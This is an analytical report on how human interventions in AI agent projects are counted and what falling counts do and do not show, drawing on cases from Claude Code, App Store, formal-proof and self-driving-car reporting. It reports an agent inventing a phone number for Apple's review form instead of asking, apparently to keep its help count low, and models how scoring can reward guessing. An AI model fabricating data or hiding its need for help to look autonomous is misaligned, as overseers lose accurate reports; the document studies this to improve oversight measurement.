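It is also sometimes unclear whether a human or the system deserves the credit. In the project's main account, the system corrected the restart fault itself by tracing it to a damaged file and creating a permanent rule. But the list of human interventions includes the same repair, and an appendix attributes the diagnosis to a human. The broader thesis also appears both as goal steering by a person and as the system changing its own goal in response to evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since a person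 may have approved or completed something the agents had begun. Without the list of interventions, a reader would give the agents all the credit.

Fei and colleagues describe the 12 interventions in H_run as irreducible, but nine are approvals or escalations, whose number depends on where the designers chose to involve a person. The designers could halve H_run by removing several of these steps, without making the agents any more capable. H_run may be the better guide to how much attention the next project will need, but the figure for how much this project depended on people is 16.

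### Interventions of unequal weight

Safdar and Saadeldin's nine entries are the opening brief, a repair to how the agent waited for jobs, access to the research literature, a move to larger models and harder data, an instruction to favour structural changes, a new routine for reading past records, a demand for bolder ideas, a new benchmark and the decision to stop. The repair was an instruction to end the turn after submitting a job instead of repeatedly checking the queue. It made the work more reliable but included no suggestion about what to investigate.

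The demand for bolder ideas came with a list of five example directions, which the agent later adapted. The final phase tested 18 hypotheses and accepted two. The more successful one used low-rank factorisation, a technique on the list, although it raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%. Safdar and Saadeldin maintain that people made only strategic interventions and that the agent chose every hypothesis, but they accept that the list shaped the direction of the work. Their claim may be literally true, but whoever put low-rank factorisation on the list had already made much of that choice.

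Access to the literature had a large effect on the kind of hypotheses the agent proposed. Before it had access, 5% of its hypotheses involved changing the model's code, and the rest only adjusted settings. Afterwards, when the agent also had permission to change the code, 76% involved code changes. The proportion of hypotheses that succeeded rose only from 36% to 38%.

It is difficult to weight interventions by type, with little for a repair and a lot for a research direction, because the same suggestion can have no visible effect at one point in a project and a clear effect at another. In the Dublin project, two of the five directions, sparse attention and state-space models, had already appeared in the opening brief. The agent took them up only after the later list, which came with a requirement for bold structural hypotheses.

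The effect of an intervention is easiest to judge when the agent has already stated a conclusion. In the second superconductivity session of *HERA*, the agent concluded that the device did not superconduct. The operator sent one message pointing out that it had not searched the whole accessible range. The agent then extended the search, found the superconductor and withdrew its conclusion. That session has an intervention count of one, the same as a session in which the operator's only message approved a change to an instrument's settings.

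### What a counting rule has to settle

The four projects treat even basic cases differently.

| | Opening brief | Planned approvals | One unit of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Left out | Counted, then classed as unavoidable | An occasion on which a person had to act |
| *HERA* | Left out | Counted if the operator sends a message | A message |
| Fei and colleagues | Counted | Counted | A correction or decision |
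| Safdar and Saadeldin | Counted | No approvals of individual experiments; changes of phase counted | A set of changes made at one time |

Counting the opening brief as an intervention makes little difference to a total of 16, but it would turn a run with no interventions into a run with one. Every run has a brief, so a rule can include or exclude it as long as the same rule applies to all the runs being compared. How much help the brief contains is more important. The agent in *HERA* could consult 29 recipes, about 45,000 words in all, on how to make measurements and what conclusions they support. None of this counts as an intervention, but if a person had sent the same advice during a session, each message would have added to the count.

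Planned approvals can affect the count even more. In the third superconductivity session, which lasted 6.6 hours, the agent was in its restricted mode, so the operator had to execute every block of measurement code. The count for that session is zero, because executing code is not sending a message. If each planned gate counted as an intervention, the count would equal the number of blocks. It makes sense to count planned and unplanned acts separately, since planned acts mostly reflect how people designed the workflow, while unplanned ones are more likely to reflect how the agent performed.

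Some prompts come from software. In the Dublin project, an automatic signal returned control to the agent after each of about 150 jobs. In CRUX #1, a helper agent woke the main agent every five minutes to check on Apple's review, which would be almost 2,900 prompts in ten days at that rate. Neither project's count includes these prompts, and that seems right, because nobody had to be there. But if a person had typed "continue" after each of the Dublin jobs, counting every message would have given about 150 interventions instead of nine. An evaluator comparing the two versions would see a large gain in autonomy from automating those messages, even though the agent made the same scientific decisions in both.

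People also fix problems before a run or between runs. Kapoor and colleagues held two rehearsals, which stopped short of submitting an app, and corrected several faults they found. They also spent about eight hours setting up accounts, permissions and logging. Their count of five interventions excludes all of this work. In the superconductivity sessions, the researchers added the operator's advice about searching the whole range to the recipe, and the next session needed no interventions. That session still relied on the advice, but it was no longer counted because it came from a document instead of a message. Excluding such fixes is fair if the question is how the finished system performs, but the result then describes a system that people have already corrected, and the count is a poor measure of how much help they gave along the way.

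Several acts may also concern a single problem. Three of the nine Dublin entries combine three changes each. One, for example, covers the demand for bolder ideas, a compulsory novelty check and the list of directions. Counting each change separately would raise the total to at least 15. Fei and colleagues also count the choice of a research proposal and the approval of its detailed plan as one intervention. Grouping acts by problem gives a better idea of how many difficulties the agent had, but counting each act is better for estimating how often somebody had to pay attention.

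If there was more than one run, the evaluator has to decide which to report. The six superconductivity sessions had 17 interventions altogether, but there were none in the last, in which the agent found and characterised the superconductor in 12.6 hours. The researchers published all six, and the protocol for their blinded trial of stacking order required them to publish every session so that they could not select a favourable one. CRUX #1, the alloy project and the Dublin project each report a single main run, so it is unclear how much their counts would vary between runs.

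The intervention rate also depends on the denominator. The alloy project had 16 interventions in 13,679 tool calls, or one for every 855, but most of those calls were single commands to the computer, so the low rate is weak evidence of independence. The Dublin project had nine interventions. That is one for every 11 hypotheses if there were about a hundred, as Safdar and Saadeldin say, or one for every 13 if there were 117, as the numbering of the hypotheses suggests. In elapsed time, nine interventions in ten weeks is about one every eight days. But jobs were waiting in the queue or training for about 90% of that time. If only the remaining week counts, people intervened more than once a day.

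Measuring interventions per elapsed hour can also make an agent look more autonomous when the human replies slowly. In the three-layer session of *HERA*, the operator intervened once before the conclusion, which is once in 16.2 active hours or once in about 27.6 elapsed hours. If the operator had taken the whole weekend to answer, the rate per elapsed hour would have been even lower.

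## Does a lower count mean a more autonomous agent?

Suppose a team settles its counting rule in advance and keeps an accurate intervention log. In March, people stepped in six times per run on average, and in June only twice. If the rule covers every kind of help that matters, people did less of the work in June, and in that sense the runs were more autonomous. Most readers will want to conclude something further, that the agent needed less help. The count alone can't support this, because other changes could have produced the same fall:

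- The tasks were easier.
- People trusted the agent more and stopped checking steps they used to check.
- People were not watching, and missed errors they would otherwise have corrected.
- The agent avoided asking for help that it should have had.

An easier mix of tasks can lower the average number of interventions per task even if the agent has not changed. Suppose an easy task takes one intervention and a hard task takes six. If half of one month's tasks are hard, the average is 3.5. If only a fifth of the next month's tasks are hard, the average falls 43%, to 2.0, although the agent needs as much help with each kind of task as before.

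### Anthropic's falling count

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code includes a drop of about this size. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell 39% between August and December, from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic had Claude sort the sessions into four levels of complexity and judge whether each task had succeeded.

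The doubling is evidence against some of the rival explanations. If staff had stopped paying attention, or if the agent had not reported its difficulties, we would expect more failures on hard tasks. Anthropic concludes that users are granting Claude more autonomy and, at least inside the company, getting better results with fewer interventions.

This reading is reasonable, but the success rate is for the hardest category of task, while the intervention average is for sessions in general. A shift towards easy sessions could have lowered the average while the agent also improved at hard ones. Separate averages for the four levels of complexity would show how much of the fall came from such a shift. Sessions may also have become shorter, leaving users fewer chances to intervene. And because Claude judged whether tasks succeeded, it could have counted a task as a success when the user had overlooked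 an error.

A change in users or tasks can easily move a measure of autonomy. The longest turns among all users had risen to over 45 minutes by early January, then became somewhat shorter after the middle of the month. Anthropic suggests that the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, had become more varied, and that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If so, turns became shorter without the agent becoming less capable. But if new users and different projects can shorten the longest turns, they can also lengthen them, and may have contributed to the earlier rise. That rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

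### Approving less and interrupting more

People show how much they trust Claude Code by how they set its permissions. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions do this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 do it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

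Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The company also says the difference may arise because experienced users take on harder tasks, which would require more human input, or because the default settings push beginners towards approving each action, whether or not they would have chosen to.

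Whether people appear to intervene more or less as they gain experience therefore depends on what counts as an intervention. Over 100 turns with two actions each, a new user might approve all 200 actions and interrupt 5 turns, while an experienced user with automatic approval might interrupt 9. The total falls from 205 to 9 if approvals count, but rises from 5 to 9 if only interruptions count, even if both users have the same agent.

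Many interruptions have little to do with the agent's need for help. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. Each of these last interruptions adds as much to the count as one that corrects a serious mistake.

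Harder tasks also don't necessarily get closer supervision. Anthropic analyzed requests that its customers' software sends to Claude and estimates that people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Another is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. If the pattern is real, an agent can look most independent on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to avoid.

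### When the agent doesn't ask

Some interventions start with a question from the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. It stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 12% of stops are requests for missing credentials or access. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and considers this an important form of oversight, though it accepts that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. If every answer counts as an intervention, an agent trained to ask will have a higher count than one trained to guess.

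The App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues includes a guess of this kind. When Apple's review form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up from a range reserved for fictional use. It did not ask the researchers for a number, although it asked them for help with its lost login details during the same run. Apple approved the app, and nobody noticed the false number until the researchers reviewed the logs. Had the agent asked, people would have stepped in six times instead of five, so the lower count came from worse behaviour.

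The researchers told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable human inputs. They write that this framing "may have encouraged" it to minimize visible requests for help, even if that meant inventing data. They are right to hedge, because there was only one main run and no comparison run with different instructions, and language models also invent details when nobody is counting their questions. The instructions did exempt obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, but it is less obvious that a request for a phone number would be exempt, and an agent unsure whether a question will count against it has a reason not to ask.

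A simple calculation shows how scoring can discourage useful questions. Suppose an evaluator deducts c points for each question and L points for each error that comes to light. If the agent guesses, it is wrong with probability p, and the evaluator discovers a wrong guess with probability d. Guessing then costs p × d × L points on average, so it gives a better score than asking whenever

p × d × L < c

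Let p be 0.3, L be 10 and c be 1. If the evaluator discovers every error, guessing loses three points on average and asking loses one, so the agent should ask. If the evaluator discovers only one error in five, guessing loses 0.6 points on average and scores better than asking, even though the guesses are wrong just as often. Training on the score would favour whichever habit scored higher, even if the agent never worked this out itself. Evaluators can reduce the problem by not deducting points for necessary questions, or by finding more of the errors. To find more errors, Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second agent that checks the first agent's actions as they happen.

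Robotics researchers have a similar concern. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines autonomy by how much a robot depends on human help to do its work, recover from failures and keep operating. It assesses autonomy together with safety, efficiency and robustness because, although fewer interventions may save money, withholding necessary help can make the work unsafe or leave it unfinished.

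### The same system with seven amounts of help

In ordinary use, the number of interventions depends on the agent, the task and the person. An experimenter can separate these influences by deciding in advance when help will arrive. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AutoResearchClaw*, using a system of agents that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes, from no human input to input at every stage. The input was scripted expert guidance, with no live participants, and each stage received the same script in every mode that provided input there.

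The modes in between differ in when people intervene as well as how often. Gate-Only has checkpoints at the literature screening, the experiment design and the final quality review. Pre-Experiment takes human input only on the literature, hypotheses and design, and Post-Experiment only on the analysis, draft and final review. CoPilot takes input at all the stages in those two modes, and can also pause when the system is uncertain. Thorough takes input at the boundaries between phases.

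| Mode | Interventions | Valid papers, out of 10 | Mean quality, from 1 to 10 | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

A paper needed a score of at least 5 for acceptance, and the number of accepted papers follows from the reported percentages of valid ones. (In their discussion of the results, Liu and colleagues give 19 interventions for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step, which doesn't match their table. Step-by-Step has more on either count.)

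Full-Auto had no interventions and the lowest mean quality of the seven modes. The zero count is not evidence of ability, because the researchers chose the number of interventions and used the same underlying system in every mode. An evaluator who saw only the counts could easily mistake the seven modes for seven agents with very different levels of independence.

The three modes with three interventions each also had different results, so the timing of the help probably mattered too. Liu and colleagues found that early guidance made experiments feasible, while late guidance kept the conclusions in line with the measurements but could not supply missing evidence. One topic was a comparison of methods for cross-validation, a way to estimate how well a model will work on new data. In Full-Auto, the system planned eight methods, got identical zeros for all of them and wrote a paper anyway, which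 scored 4. A log of that run would show a finished paper and no interventions. In CoPilot, the script instructed the system to check that the methods produced different results, and the paper scored 8.

The evidence for the ranking of the modes is limited, because there were only ten topics and the results vary between attempts. When the researchers ran Full-Auto three times on each topic and kept the best result, its mean quality rose from 4.03 to 5.62. Differences of a point between modes may therefore be due to chance, though CoPilot's 3.2-point lead over Full-Auto is harder to explain that way. The low score for Step-by-Step is puzzling, since it included the guidance at CoPilot's six stages and mostly added approvals at the others. Liu and colleagues think the extra approvals added noise, but it is hard to see how bare approvals could lower the score so much, so chance may have played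 a part. Using scripts instead of people also made the comparison cleaner, but it left out lapses in concentration and growing trust in the system, which are much of what changes the count when real people supervise an agent.

### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

California had a similar measure for self-driving cars long before AI agents were common. Since 2014, companies testing the cars on its public roads had to report each year when safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or another concern, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Each such event is called a disengagement. The DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), has a row for each one, with the date, vehicle, road type, cause, and whether the driving system,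 the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. The California Code of Regulations also required a description of the cause that a non-technical person could understand, and the number of miles each car drove autonomously each month.

This is a better intervention log than many AI projects keep, but it still did not make the companies comparable. Bigelow (2018) observed in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* that a company might have few disengagements because it tested on empty highways. The data also left out private test tracks and roads in other states, according to *Experts*, an article from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, and drivers sometimes took over simply because they felt uncomfortable. A nervous driver could therefore make the same car look worse. Companies also reported their own numbers, and most of them,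 including Cruise and Waymo, called the reports misleading, according to The Robot Report's coverage of the 2020 figures. The California DMV itself said, in an announcement about the reports due in January 2019, that they were not intended for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology.

Google's first report shows how much a single total can conceal. Consumer Watchdog reported that 272 of the 341 disengagements involved a failure of the technology. Drivers initiated the other 69 for safety reasons, but only 13 of those prevented the car from touching another object. Google stressed that it was not trying to minimise disengagements during testing. That was sensible, because rewarding drivers for a low count would encourage them to wait too long before taking over.

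California has since dropped the measure. The DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Some took effect at once and others are being phased in, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old rule covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must also report hard braking, miles travelled and vehicle immobilisations, according to California DMV's *New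 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

The department still collects a count of takeovers, but a narrower one. This should remove much of the variation caused by cautious drivers, but it also makes the count depend more on how companies explain each event. If a driver brakes because the car is approaching a cyclist too fast, the company has to decide whether the system was failing or the driver was being careful. Kapoor and colleagues had to make the same kind of decision about the crash in their harness. The department adopted the narrower measure after stakeholders argued that the old one led to burdensome overreporting. They may be right, but the companies being tested would also benefit from having fewer events to report.

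### When a falling count is informative

California's reports failed as a comparison between companies because the companies had different roads, drivers and habits. A count can work much better within one team. Suppose the same people use an agent for 40 similarly difficult software updates every month and always count interventions by the same rule. Between March and June, interventions fall from 60 to 30, while the number of successful updates stays at 36. If people were missing errors, or if the agent were making harmful guesses to avoid asking, more updates should have failed, as long as the team checks the results as carefully as before.

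The success rate has to be precise enough to reveal a problem. A rate of 90% based on 36 successes out of 40 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The team could miss a real decline of several points in a single month, so it should look at several months together. Single runs are even less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when evaluators run an agent only a few times, results can vary more between runs than between agents.

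Even when the success rate is stable, interventions may have fallen because the team trusts the agent more. Some of the interventions in March may have been unnecessary, in which case the team has learned to leave the agent alone and the agent itself has not improved. For many purposes this doesn't matter, because the team now knows it can get the same results with half as many interventions. To find out whether the agent improved, the team can give the March version some of the June tasks, with the same people supervising. It can also choose a few tasks at random each month and let the agent attempt them without help, which measures TCR@0 directly. Or it can check whether each intervention prevented an error, as Google did with its drivers' 69 takeovers.

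## Can unlogged interventions be recovered afterwards?

A team that didn't log its interventions may still be able to count them later if it has the session log. People have to keep an intervention log themselves, but the harness creates the session log automatically. An analyst can use it to count the messages that people typed to the agent. If the session log is missing too, the main evidence left is the finished work and any saved versions of it. These show what changed and when, but rarely who suggested the change.

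Even a complete session log misses interventions made outside the session. For the shop's website, an analyst could recover at most two of the three interventions from the log, because the developer corrected the time zone in her own editor.

### How to rebuild a count

The procedure has five steps:

1. Extract every user message from the session log, along with any interruptions and permission decisions.
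2. Remove the messages that software sent.
3. Merge messages about the same problem, if the counting rule works by problem.
4. Classify the rest, for example as approvals, corrections or steering.
5. Have a second person classify a sample independently, and report how often the two agree.

A filter that removes automatic messages can also remove interventions if it was made for another purpose. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who publish their agents' logs. To study the topics of the prompts, they removed messages that the harness had inserted, which they recognised by their tags. They also removed interruptions, prompts of fewer than 30 characters and duplicates. This makes sense for studying topics, but it would make a count of interventions too low. An interruption is an intervention, "no, undo that" has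 only 13 characters, and a person who types "try again" five times has intervened five times. An analyst counting interventions should keep all of these, and should list whatever the filter removes so that others can check it.

Classifying messages by keyword is quick, but it produces false positives and can miss corrections. *PersonaForge* (2026) identifies corrections by searching the user's later messages for expressions such as "wrong", "error", "failed" and "fix". The message "now fix the error page" matches two of these, though the user may just be giving the agent its next task. A polite correction such as "I meant the other file" might match none.

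Reading each message in context works better. Baumann and colleagues had a language model read the conversation before each prompt and decide whether the user was correcting the agent, rejecting its work, reporting a failure or doing none of these. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in one of these ways in about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent in only 4.5%. Someone who counted only interruptions would therefore miss most of the occasions on which users objected to the agent's work. (The researchers warn against taking the model's labels at face value.)

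Some messages are too mild to be clear corrections. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that recreates real coding sessions with a simulated user, gives explicit corrections full weight and nudges less weight. This is reasonable, but a weighted total of ten could mean ten corrections or a much larger number of nudges, so a report should also give the number of each.

A second coder shows whether the categories are clear enough for other people to apply. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), a study of programmers working with a human partner and an AI agent, had two people independently classify 1,127 of 3,138 user utterances. Their agreement was high, at 0.853 on Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa but measures agreement between two people. After they resolved their disagreements, a language model classified the remaining utterances. If there are only a hundred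 or so messages, two people can classify them all.

### The Munkres textbook

In *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a count of human interventions for a large mathematical project. In March and early April 2026, AI agents translated the general topology chapters of Munkres' textbook into Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof. The agents wrote all 85,472 lines of code and proved 806 results. Whenever an agent finished or stalled, a script sent it the same prompt, which told it to read and follow a file of instructions.

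The session log contains 764 user messages, excluding system messages. The script sent 635 and people sent 129. Bryant and colleagues classify 59 of those 129 as corrections, in which someone told the agent to stop doing something undesirable. The agent produced 50,119 messages in the same log, so the apparent rate of human help depends heavily on what counts as an intervention.

| What counts as an intervention | Number | Agent messages per intervention |
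|---|---|---|
| Any user message | 764 | 66 |
| A message from a person | 129 | 389 |
| A correction | 59 | 849 |

The script's prompts should not count, for the same reason as the automatic signals in the Dublin project. The 59 corrections are a guide to how often the agent misbehaved and somebody noticed. All 129 messages from people are a better measure of how often people stepped in, because the other 70 presumably include directions about what to work on, which can shape a project more than a complaint about a slow command does.

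The count also depends on whether messages about the same fault are merged. Nine of the 59 corrections were about the agent using automatic proof commands that searched without limit until they timed out. In one of them, the person complained that they had been through this several times already. Counting the nine as one problem reduces the total to 51.

Bryant and colleagues describe the interaction as about 83% automated, because the script sent 635 of the 764 messages. This percentage depends partly on how often the agent stopped. If it had stopped twice as often, the script would have sent 1,270 messages and the interaction would have been 91% automated, even though people would still have sent only 129.

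The log also covers only part of the project. From 2 to 13 March, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, working in a different harness, wrote all the definitions and theorem statements and proved the major results of the early chapters. Claude Opus 4.6 then completed the remaining proofs in Claude Code from 21 March to 3 April. All 129 messages come from this later phase. Giving 129 as the total for the whole project would mean assuming that nobody intervened while ChatGPT was choosing the definitions that everything else depends on. Scaling the figure up by the number of days would be little better, because the model, the harness and the working method all changed between the phases.

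### 229 prompts or 836

Another project published two very different counts of human prompts for the same work. In March 2026, the mathematician Vasily Ilin supervised AI agents that proved a theorem about the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau system, a set of equations for the motion of charged plasma. They wrote the proof in Lean, which, like Isabelle/HOL, checks each step. Ilin, in *Clawristotle*, his public summary of the project, reports 229 human prompts. So does a conference abstract, *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau Equilibrium*. But the title of one of the project's charts gives 836 interactive prompts and 210 automated ones. The caption under the same chart gives 229 human prompts, 27,186 agent turns and a ratio of 119 to one. The ratio is much lower with the larger count of prompts:

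27,186 ÷ 229 ≈ 119

27,186 ÷ 836 ≈ 33

The project's count of 229 excludes bare slash commands and context continuations. A slash command, such as /prove or /critique, starts a saved routine. A context continuation is a message that lets the agent carry on after the harness has shortened a long conversation. The chart's colour key attributes the 836 interactive prompts to the human, but "interactive" is not defined further. The excluded messages probably account for much of the difference of 607 prompts. The harness shortened the conversation 164 times, so even if the chart counted a context continuation each time, 443 prompts would remain.

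It was right to exclude context continuations, since they do not need a person. But if Ilin typed the slash command /prove when he could have typed /critique, he was deciding what the agent should do next, and a count of human decisions should include that. If most of the 443 were commands he typed, 229 is much too low as a count of how often he directed the agent. The ratio of 119 to one is therefore best read as agent turns per written human prompt, excluding typed commands.

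According to the abstract, the project's repository contains all 229 prompts. Most projects share less, and readers can use the prompts to redo the classification. But these prompts had already been filtered, so readers can't tell from them what the filter removed. To check the difference between 229 and 836, a reader would need the unfiltered session logs and the filtering rule.

Neither count measures how closely Ilin supervised the work. By the project's estimate, he spent about 50 hours on active supervision, much of it watching the agent in real time. The 229 prompts average one every 13 minutes over that time. He also read the key definitions and theorem statements to check that they meant what he intended. When he found one correct, he may have typed nothing, so a count of prompts would not include the check.

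### What is missing from the session log

Some kinds of human involvement leave no reliable trace in a session log, however carefully an analyst reads it:

- edits that people make outside the session
- restarts of a machine, a process or the agent itself
- changes to the harness, its permissions or its standing instructions
- advice that reaches the user in conversation, by email or on a forum
- runs that somebody discarded

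Saved versions of files can reveal some unlogged edits. Baumann and colleagues replayed every change an agent made to a file, in order, and compared the result with the version the developer finally saved to the project. They found that people had deleted about 30% of the lines agents wrote. A user can delete a line without sending a message, so a count of messages would miss many of these deletions. This comparison can be wrong if a person and an agent change the same file at the same time, and the researchers could clearly match sessions to saved code in only 47.7% of cases. The comparison also doesn't show when a user deleted the lines. A deletion made after the agent had finished was a judgement on the result and did not affect the run.

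Changes to standing instructions are easy to overlook because the agent receives them through automatic prompts. In the Munkres project, the instruction file was revised eight times, each time in response to a particular failure. On 24 March, after repeated trouble with runaway proof commands, a revision added an "absolute rule" that the agent must outline each proof first, with a placeholder at every step. From then on, each automatic prompt directed the agent to a file containing that rule. If a person revises such a file in their own editor, the session log may show only that the agent later read a different text.

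Outside advice can be just as hard to trace. After Ilin announced the plasma result on an online forum, a maintainer of Lean's mathematics library pointed out an error in the theorem statement. The statement required some functions to be analytic, a stronger condition than the smoothness Ilin had intended. Neither he nor the agent had noticed the error in ten days of work. In a session log, the correction would look like Ilin's own idea.

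Even very large collections of logs can omit discarded runs. SWE-chat includes a session only if the developer saves the resulting work to the project, so sessions in which the developer abandoned everything are missing. These probably include some of the sessions with the most human effort and the worst results. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each deserved a score of zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100. A team that tries an agent several times and keeps only the log of the best attempt has the same problem on a smaller scale.

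The people involved may remember some unlogged interventions, so it is worth going through the log with them soon after the run. But they can easily forget a ten-second restart, or remember a colleague's suggestion as their own. Fei and colleagues avoided some of these gaps by requiring people to steer the alloy project only through its record, but a team has to adopt such a rule before the run begins.

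### Why the result is a minimum

The true number of interventions, N, follows from the rebuilt count, C:

N = C − F + M

F is the number of false positives, or counted items that were not interventions. M is the number of interventions the count missed. Suppose a keyword search flags 80 messages in a log as corrections. An analyst reads them and finds that 25 were new tasks or repeated messages about a problem already counted, which leaves 55. M is unknown but can't be negative, so people made at least 55 corrections.

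Without the reading, 80 would be neither a minimum nor a maximum, because the true number would be 65 if M were 10 and 95 if M were 40. The analyst must therefore remove the false positives before calling a rebuilt count a lower bound on human involvement. The bound also holds only for one counting rule. In the Munkres project, 129 is a minimum for interventions of all kinds during the logged phase, but not for corrections.

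If we know the minimum amount of help an agent received, we can calculate the maximum rate at which it succeeded without help. Suppose an agent completes six of ten tasks, and the log shows no human messages after the brief in four of those six. TCR@0 is then at most 40%, provided the messages counted in the other two were genuine interventions. It could be lower, because somebody may have helped with those four tasks outside the session.

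Minimums are also poor evidence for comparing agents. If people stepped in at least 12 times for one agent and at least 20 times for another, the first may still have had more help. Its user may have edited files directly, while the other user typed every correction into the session. The comparison is more reliable if the same people supervised both agents in the same way, because the two counts are then more likely to miss a similar number of interventions.

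### Asking where the agent needed help

Another approach is to ignore the messages and judge from the agent's actions where a person should have stepped in. This requires only the actions and their results, so it is attractive when human messages are missing from the record. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested whether people agree on such judgements.

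Three trained annotators examined the same run, in which an agent took 56 actions to repair a fault in an astronomy program. They worked separately from the same written instructions. For each action, they decided whether somebody should have told the agent to pause, to reflect on alternatives or to clarify what it was unsure about. The instructions said interventions should be the exception, but one annotator marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification. Modgil discarded those answers, explained the task again and asked for a second attempt.

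In their final answers, the three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Together they flagged 23 different actions. Six of these had flags from two annotators, and none had flags from all three.

| Annotators | Actions both flagged | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.349 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.092 |
| B and C | 0 | −0.181 |

Simple percentages would make the agreement look much better. A and B gave the same answer on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%, but 45 of these were actions that neither had flagged. Given how few actions each flagged, chance alone would produce about 78% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

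(0.857 − 0.781) ÷ (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.35

Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for more than two people, was 0.047 across all three annotators, barely above chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The annotators also agreed little on what kind of help the agent needed. Alpha was 0.226 for reflecting and −0.106 for clarifying, and one annotator never chose to pause the agent.

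With one run and three annotators, this study is too small to show how much people disagree in general, and they might agree more often about a run with a single obvious disaster. But the contrast with the kappa of 0.853 for the programmers' utterances is plausible, because it is easier to agree on whether a recorded sentence is a correction than on whether somebody should have spoken at a point where nobody did.

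Language models were no more dependable as judges. Modgil gave three models the same instructions. The smallest, GPT-5.4 mini, never recommended an intervention. The larger GPT-5.4 recommended reflection at two actions when given only the agent's last three thoughts, but at 18 when given the whole run up to that point. Claude recommended reflection at six actions in one test and 13 in another with the same settings. An analyst's count could therefore change with the model, the amount of context, or a repeat of the same test.

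Even perfect agreement among the annotators would not recover the number of interventions, because needing help is different from receiving it. The agent in Modgil's study worked autonomously and eventually fixed the fault, so an analyst who counted the annotators' flags as interventions would report 8, 6 or 15 for a run that had none. The flags would also miss any interventions made while the agent was doing well. Many Claude Code users step in at such points because they want to take the next step themselves. Flags can help an analyst choose which parts of a long log to read closely, but the analyst still has to find evidence there that somebody helped.

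## What do blocked attempts, dead ends and replanning events record?

When nobody logged the interventions in a run, a report often describes the agent's failed actions, dropped approaches and changes of plan instead. These are easier to find than unlogged help because most of them leave some trace in the session log. But two analysts can get very different counts from the same log unless they define each event the same way.

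A blocked attempt is a single action. A dead end is a line of work, which may include hundreds of actions. A replanning event is a change of plan, which can happen without any failure, such as when a user asks for something else. One missing password can produce all three, so the definitions also have to prevent double counting.

### Blocked attempts

A blocked attempt is an action that did not take effect because of an error, a rule, a check or a missing permission. To code one, an analyst has to find both the action and the response that stopped it. In most logs, these are a tool call and the error message directly after it.

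In the example of the shop's website, the agent made a blocked attempt when it tried to read the live database and got an access error. The two failed tests resemble blocked attempts but don't count as ones, because the harness ran the tests as the agent told it to, and the results only showed that the code was still wrong. The request to install a package is not a blocked attempt either, because the developer approved it and the installation went ahead.

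| What stopped the action | Example | Common coding error |
|---|---|---|
| An error | A command names a file that does not exist | Counting a warning that did not stop the command |
| A failed check | The harness rejects a change because a test fails | Counting every failed test |
| A refused permission | The agent's account may not read a database | Counting a request that the user approved |
| An exhausted budget | The harness ends the run at its time limit | Counting a run that the agent chose to end |

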